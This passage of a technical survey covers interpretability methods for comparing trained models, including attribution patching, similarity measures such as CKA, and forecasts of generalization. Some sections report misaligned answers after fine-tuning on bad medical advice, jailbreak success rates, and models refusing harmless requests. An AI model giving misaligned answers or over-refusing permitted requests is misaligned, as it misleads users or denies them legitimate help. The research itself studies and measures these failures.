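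Giving the original model the fine-tuned model's vectors generally transferred habits, such as always answering in German, but mostly did not transfer skills, such as extracting records into a structured format. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original never did. When the original used the fine-tuned model's vectors for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's vectors removed most of the learned habits and dispositions but usually had much less effect on the skills.

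Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the last prompt token and the fixed text around the user's message, which was identical in every training example. Latent attribution averages over the prompt, so it suits behaviours that arise while the model processes the prompt, but it could miss a skill that depends on changed weights while the model generates its response. However, Loos and Eberle mostly used a light form of fine-tuning. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to depend less on their own stored vectors.

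### Edge attribution patching

Researchers also compare circuits, which are small subnetworks responsible for a particular task. A circuit's components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (layers that process each token separately). Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a circuit can be drawn as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input.

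Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching to find such circuits. It runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the right answer, for example by swapping a name. If $e$ is the activation that an edge carries and $M$ measures performance, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, the importance of the edge is

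$$\left|(e_{\text{corrupted}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\frac{\partial M}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}\right|.$$

The method averages the term inside the bars over many prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges as the circuit. The number of passes per pair doesn't depend on the number of edges. The method uses the same approximation as latent attribution, but with a corrupted prompt in place of the average activation.

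On two of three tasks with known circuits, the method recovered the circuit better than the leading automated method of the time. But its individual scores were inaccurate. In a model small enough to run exact patching on, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the rest of the network, which responds nonlinearly to the change in activation. If $\delta$ is that change and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the largest term the approximation omits is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. When this term is about as large as the estimate, the estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated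 its effect by a factor of 4.4. The omitted term was 1.32 times as large as the estimate, and adding it moved the head up to 12th.

A version of this correction that takes several small steps helps much more on some tasks than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average error for the five most important components from 19.8% to 3.5% when the task was choosing the right name, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% when the task was recalling facts.

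The uncorrected error also depends on the model. On factual recall it was 41.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 68.7% for Pythia-410M, so an apparent difference between two models' circuits may come partly from the approximation. Running exact patching on the components that seem to differ most would show whether the difference is real.

### Circuits before and after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses edge attribution patching to compare four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The second model in each pair is the first after further training. In three pairs, this training was online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers and learns from their rewards. In the fourth, it was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model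 learns from pairs of better and worse answers that are largely fixed in advance.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues estimated how much removing each edge would affect a model's loss on its own solutions to mathematics problems. After online reinforcement learning, the average edge score usually rose. On the MATH benchmark, using the longest stretch of text tested, it increased by 7% for DeepSeek-Math and 13% for Mistral. The scores were also more evenly spread, with fewer extreme values. DPO also reduced the extreme values, but it did not consistently raise the average. The researchers suggest that online training exposes a model to more varied solutions, which strengthens pathways it had hardly used, and that this may explain why the model generalizes better.

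The link to performance is the weak part of this explanation. To be fair, the comparison used only questions that both models had answered correctly, with solutions of similar length. This excluded every question that only one model answered correctly, and those questions make up the whole performance gap. The stronger edges might let the trained model solve harder problems, but showing that would require weakening them and counting how many of the newly solved problems the model then gets wrong. The contrast with DPO is also based on a single pair of models. The results of an additional experiment, which varied how randomly a model sampled its answers during online training, did fit the explanation.

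### Refusal circuits under three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods more directly by applying them to the same base models. They used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds an explanation of why a request is safe or harmful, and in ORPO the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two methods used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used 11,179, so the data were not perfectly matched.

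The resulting models behaved very differently. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Base model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
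| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the circuits. They used exact patching to locate the five most influential layers and attribution patching to choose five attention heads, then measured the effects of those heads and the layers' MLP blocks by exact patching. An effect of 1 means that patching the component fully switches the model from refusal to compliance, and a negative effect means that the component suppresses refusal.

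In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 suppressed refusal after all three kinds of training. Its effect was −0.33 with supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 with reasoning training and −0.15 with ORPO, which matches how the three rank by attack success rate. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly, and every measured component had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47. Reasoning training produced an uneven circuit, in which one MLP block had an effect of −0.44 and the attention heads had almost none. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

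The first step of the search was safer than relying on attribution patching throughout, because Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution scores sometimes had the opposite sign from the exact effects, especially after training with reasoning. But exact patching can't recover a head that the approximation left out of the top five, and similar components are still hard to rank. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 on average for the reasoning version, but only 0.45 for the supervised version and 0.39 for ORPO. A list of the top components would therefore be a poor way to compare the supervised and ORPO versions.

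The steering experiments don't show that the circuit differences cause the differences in safety. Steering the suppressive head in Llama made the model repeat a single token, and steering single heads in Gemma hardly changed its safety. Since all three versions of a model share a starting point, a better test would be to copy the head's output from the ORPO version into the supervised one and see whether more attacks fail.

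The layers with the largest causal effect under patching aren't necessarily the best ones to steer to change a behaviour. In the reasoning version of Gemma, steering the layers with the highest patching effects reduced successful attacks from 38.0% to 32.8%. Steering earlier layers, chosen because their activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, reduced them from 36.0% to 17.2%. Each figure comes from one run, but supervised Qwen showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that patching replaces a layer's whole state, while steering adds a single direction, which may work better when more layers remain to act on it.

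### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can also matter for a task without revealing anything specific to that task. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score in at least half of the task's examples.

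Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example, but removing it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but inconsistent. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example. Sparse-autoencoder latents, tested in one model, gave results similar to those for neurons. Li and Subramani removed components by setting them to zero, which can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, but replacing them with averages led to the same conclusions.

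If an MLP block's effect on refusal changes with the training method, its effect on arithmetic may have changed too. This is a serious problem for comparisons of trained models that use whole heads and MLP blocks. In Llama, steering towards refusal at a moderate strength reduced the supervised version's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero, so refusal and ordinary ability clearly overlap in that model. Measuring the same components on an unrelated task would help show whether a difference between two models is specific to the behaviour being studied.

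The attribution method affects the resulting circuit even more than the task does. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task and model, and the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of the methods produced for different tasks shared 56%. Circuits from two models are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both.

The choice of prompts can change the circuit as well. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that different corrupted prompts can lead to different circuits for the same task, and that a circuit found with one template doesn't always carry over to paraphrases. Their method needs no corrupted prompts. It averages gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, finds the few directions that explain most of the variation in the averages, and scores components by how much they contribute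 to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as edge attribution patching or better. Paraphrases also give a baseline for comparing two models. If rewording the prompts changes each model's circuit as much as switching models does, the circuits are no evidence that the models differ.

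## Measuring how similar two networks' representations are

A representation similarity score reduces the comparison of two networks to one number, whereas circuits and latents give a researcher long lists of parts to compare. The researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the activations of one layer in each, and computes how alike the two layers are. The layers can differ in size because the score depends only on how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. The score takes little computation, so it would be very convenient if it tracked differences in behaviour.

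### Centred kernel alignment

One widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let $X$ be a table of A's activations, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for B. Subtract each column's mean, then compute the $n\times n$ matrices $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive if inputs $i$ and $j$ push A's layer away from its average in the same direction. CKA measures how well the two matrices match:

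$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the matrices are identical up to scale.

Suppose four episodes of the coin game cover every combination of coin and marker positions, and the recorded layer has one unit in each agent. A's unit is −1 when the coin is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. B's unit encodes the marker's position in the same way.

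| Coin, marker | A's unit | B's unit |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | −1 | −1 |
| left, right | −1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | −1 |
| right, right | 1 | 1 |

$K_{ij}$ is 1 if the coin is on the same side in both episodes and −1 otherwise, and $L_{ij}$ is defined the same way for the marker. Of the 16 products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$, eight are 1 and eight are −1, so the numerator is 0 and CKA is 0. In training episodes, where the marker is always correct, $K$ and $L$ are identical and CKA is 1. If the marker is wrong in 20% of episodes, CKA is 0.36. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to compute it.

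### What the measures ignore

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, multiplying them all by one number, or adding a constant to a unit doesn't change CKA. This is sensible, because the next layer can undo any of these changes. But stretching the activations along one direction does change CKA, even though the next layer can undo that too.

Suppose networks P and Q each have one unit for the coin and one for the marker. In P, the coin unit is ±3 and the marker unit is ±1, and in Q the sizes are swapped. Both networks move left or right according to the sign of the coin unit, so they always act the same way, but four common similarity measures give very different results on the four episodes above.

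| Measure | Result for P and Q | Value for identical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0 | 1 |

Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. Its result is unaffected by any invertible linear change, including stretches, so it rates P and Q as identical. Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, on a scale from 0 to 2 after normalization. Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's $k$ closest inputs that the two networks have in common. With $k=1$, the closest episode in P is the one with the same coin position, and in Q it is the one with the same marker direction.

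The scores also have different chance levels. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compute the average score after randomly shuffling which input in one network goes with which in the other. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it is $k/(n-1)$ for every pair of networks. For CKA it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}(K)=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2},$$

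where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. For P and Q the chance level is 0.41, so their score of 0.22 is worse than chance. With a thousand inputs and 100 effective directions in each network, it is about 0.1. Networks that spread their activations over more directions get higher CKA for free, and a ranking of pairs by raw CKA may partly rank them by this.

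Nearest-neighbour overlap has the drawback of depending on the number of test images. When Shi and colleagues kept $k$ at 10 and increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, each image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions.

### Scores that move while behaviour stays put

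P and Q show that a low CKA doesn't imply different behaviour, and a high CKA doesn't imply the same behaviour either. If a copy of P chose its moves by the sign of its marker unit instead, its layer and P's would have a CKA of 1, but the two networks would move differently whenever the marker was wrong.

A single unusual input can also lower CKA. Suppose a copy of A has the same unit, except that its value in the last of the four episodes is 9 instead of 1. An agent that moves right whenever the unit is positive still takes the same actions as before, but the CKA between A and the copy is 0.53. Davari and colleagues (2022) analysed this sensitivity in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* and found that they could often change CKA a great deal without substantially changing what a model does.

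*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) compared neural representations across subjects, using a training objective that rewarded high CKA. Training raised CKA on the training batches. But as the weight of this reward increased from 0 to 30, a separate measure of similarity on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.248 to 0.236.

Scores also differ between networks that nobody has manipulated. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Models trained on a single task reached high accuracy on all but one task, which a model couldn't learn alone, yet CKA varied substantially between seeds of the same task. Training on two or three tasks raised the average CKA to about 0.85 in the later layers, even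 between models with no task in common. A network can evidently solve one task with many different representations of the cities, and each added task reduces the number that work.

### Tests against accuracy

Similarity may still track behaviour in ordinary trained networks, at least on average. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested this on a large set of models, using the most accurate one as a reference. The paper computed every other model's distance from the reference and difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

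The encouraging result came from 100 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a test in which word overlap between the sentences is misleading. Low accuracy on such a test is a typical shortcut failure. The distances between representations correlated with this accuracy at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for a weighted form of canonical correlation. Ding and colleagues had computed all the distances on ordinary sentences, so the representations contained some information about failures on sentences they had not shown the models.

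The result didn't hold for models that differed in both their original training and their fine-tuning. For 100 smaller BERT models, the best correlation was 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.12 on a test with numbers. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, it was 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets of models, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

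They also deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. CKA didn't register a bigger difference than the one between two seeds until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. A few high-variance directions dominate CKA, so it may barely register a policy's shortcut that occupies a low-variance direction. Weighted canonical correlation was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network.

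Later benchmarks mostly confirm that the relation is weak. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on language, image and graph networks. One test correlated similarity with differences in ordinary test accuracy among ten models that varied only by seed. In the three examples reported in detail, one for each type of network, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.42, and CKA's was 0.36 for images and −0.06 for language. No measure was best across all the tests. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) returned to the hard BERT set with AD-CKA, a variant designed to compare whole networks. AD-CKA raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. This is real progress, but the correlations are still too weak to predict reliably how any particular model will perform.

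Another *ReSi* test covers shortcuts. Klabunde and colleagues added a cue to the training data that matched the label always, sometimes or only by chance, and trained five models at each level. They then tested whether similarity measures gave higher scores to pairs of models from the same level than to pairs from different levels, using test inputs where the cue was random. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network and a graph network but 0.38 for BERT. The best result for BERT was 0.64, from a nearest-neighbour measure. Similarity scores can therefore separate models that use a shortcut from models that don't, but they work much better for some networks than for others.

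### Agents trained with different objectives

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) found a systematic difference between agents that solve the same task. They trained one agent with DQN, which learns to estimate future reward, and one with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Both had the same architecture up to the output layers and learned to reach a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices.

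Halvagal and colleagues examined which situations each agent represents alike, rather than computing one score for the two agents. They measured the cosine similarity between an agent's activations for two positions, using two kinds of pair. In a symmetric pair, the positions are equivalent once the actions are relabelled. For example, if the goal is in the top right corner of a two-by-two grid, going up from the square below it is equivalent to going right from the square beside it. In a same-action pair, the best action is the same in both positions.

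DQN learned similar representations for pairs of symmetric positions, while PPO did so for pairs with the same action. Only 5% of the same-action pairs were also symmetric, so overlap between the two kinds of pair can't explain PPO's pattern. To find the cause, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent that estimates future reward, as DQN does, but learns only from current play, as PPO does. Its representations resembled DQN's, so the learning objective seems to matter more than how the agent collects its data. The same pattern appeared in the pole-balancing task Cartpole and in Pong, though DQN's preference for symmetric pairs was weaker there.

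These differences had no effect on success in the maze, but they may affect what the agents can learn next. When Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then on another, DQN mostly benefited from the first game, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The exception for DQN was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the screen's symmetry changes. This fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from three games and three seeds, and they describe the link as a correlation. Training PPO to represent symmetric positions alike, then repeating the transfer, would test the explanation properly.

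When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, the DQN agents lost nearly all their reward while the PPO agents lost almost none, so DQN's representations do not generalize better in every way.

### Agents from different seeds

Two agents trained by the same method can also end up with different representations. Shi and colleagues point out a reason specific to reinforcement learning. Each run collects its own training data by acting, so small initial differences in behaviour can lead to different data, which then shape the representation.

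They illustrate this with a toy task from earlier work. An agent chooses between two branches and has to fit three features into a representation with only two dimensions, so some features must share a direction. Which ones share depends on the branch the agent settles on, and that depends on where its policy starts. If a run has probability $q$ of starting on one side of the tipping point, two runs end with the same arrangement with probability

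$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

This is 0.5 when $q=0.5$ and 0.82 when $q=0.9$. Replaying past experience can bring every run to the better branch if that branch's reward is high enough, and the arrangements then agree. Shi and colleagues did not themselves test this on trained agents, but they cite experiments in which PPO agents that initially favoured different actions also developed different overlaps between features.

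In this account, dissimilar representations go with dissimilar policies, but another result in the same paper implies that they can also arise between networks that perform equally well. A linear autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only weighted sums. Many versions of its inner layer allow equally good reconstruction, and with plain gradient descent the random starting weights determine which version a run reaches. Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several finite sample sizes, and no pair at any size came within 0.01 of perfect CKA. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the runs agree reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. Several of the theory's predictions failed in more realistic image networks, so it is unclear how much of the variation between ordinary seeds has this cause.

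A low score between two agents may therefore reflect different policies or only different starting weights. Comparing the agents' actions on the same states is a simple way to tell which, and a sensible first step.

### The distance between training and test scenes

A different use of representations compares one agent with itself. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent trained on clean images and tested with a distracting background. Let $\phi(s)$ be its representation of a clean scene and $\phi(f(s))$ its representation of the same scene with the distraction. Suppose the distance between the two is never more than $\varrho$. If the distraction is the only change, their bound on the difference in return is

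$$\bigl|V_{\text{test}}-V_{\text{train}}\bigr|\le L_r L_\pi\,\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The disturbance moves the representation by at most $\varrho$, so the action changes by at most $L_\pi\varrho$, where $L_\pi$ limits how sharply the policy responds to its representation. The reward then changes by at most $L_rL_\pi\varrho$, where $L_r$ limits how sharply reward depends on the action. The last factor is the discounted sum over the $T+1$ steps of an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, 1,000 steps, both limits equal to 1 and $\varrho=0.1$, the gap is at most about 10.

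On long tasks, the real gap may be larger than the bound. The proof compares rewards along one fixed sequence of states, but a distracted agent that takes a slightly different action will be in a slightly different state at the next step, and these errors can accumulate. Also, although a small $\varrho$ limits the gap, a large $\varrho$ doesn't imply that a gap exists, because the policy may ignore whatever part of the representation changed.

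Lyu and colleagues measured the distance for six training methods on simulated control tasks, changing only the colours or background of each trajectory. DrQ, which often fails in unfamiliar scenes, generally had the largest distance. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalize well, had small distances on most tasks. Six methods is a small sample, and raw distances aren't comparable across networks. Dividing a representation by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten makes $\varrho$ ten times smaller and $L_\pi$ ten times larger without changing the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore also measured how much the actions changed, and found much the same ranking. The change in action is arguably the better measure, since it doesn't depend on the scale of an internal layer.

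This design works because every distracted scene has a clean counterpart. CKA also needs such pairs, which new game levels don't have. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) examined the CKA between 1,024 frames from training levels and 1,024 different frames from new levels. The scores were far above chance, but they reflected how far into an episode each frame occurred, so they don't show that the network represents old and new levels alike. Comparing training frames with other training frames from the same moments in an episode gave the same value, and shuffling the frames made both scores drop sharply. Dividing each score by its chance level also reduced the ratio between two networks' scores in the game fruitbot from 3.44 to 1.14.

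### Direction and features

CKA gives the same value whichever network comes first, so it can't show which of two policies is better. Ding and colleagues got around this by measuring each model's distance from the most accurate one, but to choose that model they needed the out-of-distribution accuracies that a forecaster would want to predict. A symmetric score is better suited to an outcome that two networks produce together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), for instance, higher CKA between language models was associated with better results in cooperative games.

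One number for a whole layer can't identify the responsible feature either. A CKA of 0 between A and B could mean that B represents the marker, the colour of the wall or random noise. Crosscoders avoid this problem by sorting individual latents into shared and exclusive ones. A similarity measure can also be informative about a single feature if the inputs isolate it, as Halvagal and colleagues' pairs of positions do. For example, we could flip only the marker and measure how far each agent's representation moves. But P's representation would also move, even though P never uses the marker.

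Reference models can help show which cue B's layer is organized around. A researcher could train one network to report the coin's position and another to report the marker's, then compare B's layer with both on episodes where the two cues disagree. Greater similarity to the marker network would suggest that B's layer is organized around the marker, and so give a reason to suspect a shortcut. But Q would raise the same suspicion, because its marker unit is three times as large as its coin unit, even though Q goes to the coin every time.

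## Predicting generalization from the internals of many trained models

To find out how often such suspicions are right, a researcher needs many policies that score equally well in training. The researcher records each policy's internals on familiar inputs, uses only those recordings to predict how it will behave under new conditions, and then tests the predictions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with hundreds of small transformers.

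### Two rules for bracket strings

Li and colleagues trained 270 models to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols. A string of length $n$ satisfies the counting rule if

$$o(n)=c(n),$$

and the nesting rule if it also has $o(j)\ge c(j)$ for every $j$. The string `(())` satisfies both rules, while `())(` satisfies only the counting rule.

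Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get perfect training accuracy with either rule, just as the coin and the marker both lead to the reward. The 1,000 test strings satisfied only the counting rule, so a model that counts accepts all of them and a model that checks nesting rejects all of them. Test accuracy is the share of these strings that a model rejects.

The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 models with different starting weights or data orders. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, but they differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every test string, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the test strings, and all of these had two or three layers.

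Another 18 models accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had planned. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that tends to remove unused parts of a network.

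### Heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())(((`, the surplus of opening brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the third position is a violation.

An attention head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or gives every violation less. A head is hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. A model that only counts doesn't need to locate the violations, so a hierarchical head is a reasonable sign that the model represents nesting.

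Nearly all of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head gives more attention to violations if the last position is a violation, and otherwise gives more to the other positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the test strings. The absence of such a head is less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most test strings had none. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so some models may do so without a visible pattern.

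### What a forecast has to beat

Li and colleagues then tested predictions on models they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model scores higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Random models held out | Whole training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
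| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The 15 attention statistics include the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The training settings are depth, number of heads and weight decay. For the first column, the researchers fitted each predictor on 150 models and tested it on the other 120, repeating this 50 times. For the second, they held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay.

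For familiar combinations of training settings, the settings predicted the rule a model learned better than its internals did. Anyone proposing a forecast based on a model's internals should therefore report this baseline, which requires no access to the network. The settings were almost useless for a new combination, however, and heads can distinguish models trained with identical settings. In every multilayer setting where the models' behaviour varied widely, models without a hierarchical head had a median test accuracy no higher than the bottom quartile of models with one.

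The general statistics predicted generalization at least as well as the hierarchical heads did, although they don't involve nesting. The forecast therefore doesn't require interpreting a head correctly, which makes it more practical but weaker evidence that the interpretation is correct.

### Forming questions

The second population consisted of 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, the first auxiliary verb was always the main clause's auxiliary, so a model could get the right answer by moving the first auxiliary to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical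 rule moves "does".

These models differed essentially only in their seeds, so their training settings can't predict which ones follow the hierarchical rule. Li and colleagues checked whether each model had an attention head in its first three layers that, just before the question begins, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted whether a model followed the hierarchical rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

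Of the 79 models, 59 had the head, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the hierarchical rule. These made up 85% of all the models that mostly used the rule, which implies a total of about 53. Guessing "hierarchical" every time would therefore give a baseline accuracy of 67%, and predicting from whether a model has the head raises this only to about 72%.

The definition of the head may be part of the problem. In familiar sentences the first auxiliary is always the main one, so a head that just attends to the first auxiliary also meets the definition. But in the bracket task, familiar strings include violations, so they can be used to test whether a head distinguishes them.

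### Ablating the predictive heads

If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, disabling their attention patterns should make models follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this in the bracket models by making every head spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens. Test accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each attention pattern with its average, had the same effects. Sign-matching heads made models follow the nesting rule less closely, even though they were more common in models that followed it.

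For this comparison, the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they instead classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, ablation tended to reduce test accuracy for both types. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings consistently favour violations on the test strings. So the improvement applies to heads that a researcher can identify only after seeing the new data. Those heads also correlate with the nesting rule, but they aren't exactly the ones used in the forecasts.

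One plausible explanation for the harm is that every test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation, and a sign-matching head attends to the other non-violations. All attention goes to non-violations in a valid string too, so this head's output may lead the later layers to classify the string as valid. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

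Ablation on familiar strings revealed little of this. It reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. In either case, ablating a component only on familiar inputs can't show that it is unimportant on new ones.

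In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. These heads predicted the hierarchical rule but did not measurably support or suppress it. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

A component can predict a behaviour without causing it if the same training process produces both. A model that learns to represent nesting may develop several heads that carry this information, so finding any one of them suggests that the model has learned the rule. That evidence is enough to choose between two finished models but not to repair one, because strengthening the sign-matching heads would probably make a model follow the nesting rule less.

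### Predicting the errors of one model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the most reliable predictors are features with a causal role. They predicted which answers from a single language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are correct. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. In a simple description of the solution, the model compares the price with each bound and then combines the results.

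Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Find the part of the model's activations that carries an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison. Activation patching confirms this if the answer changes as the description predicts.
2. Run the model on the new input whose answer is in doubt, and record the same part.
3. Insert it into runs on several other inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
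4. Count how often the resulting answers agree with the description. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the original answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the activation at the last prompt token. On the price task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 under familiar conditions, but this fell to 0.63 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. After this change, confidence also reached 0.63 at best, while simulation reached 0.86. Simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts they tested. One exception was an increase in length in an instruction-following task, where confidence scored 0.93 and simulation 0.86.

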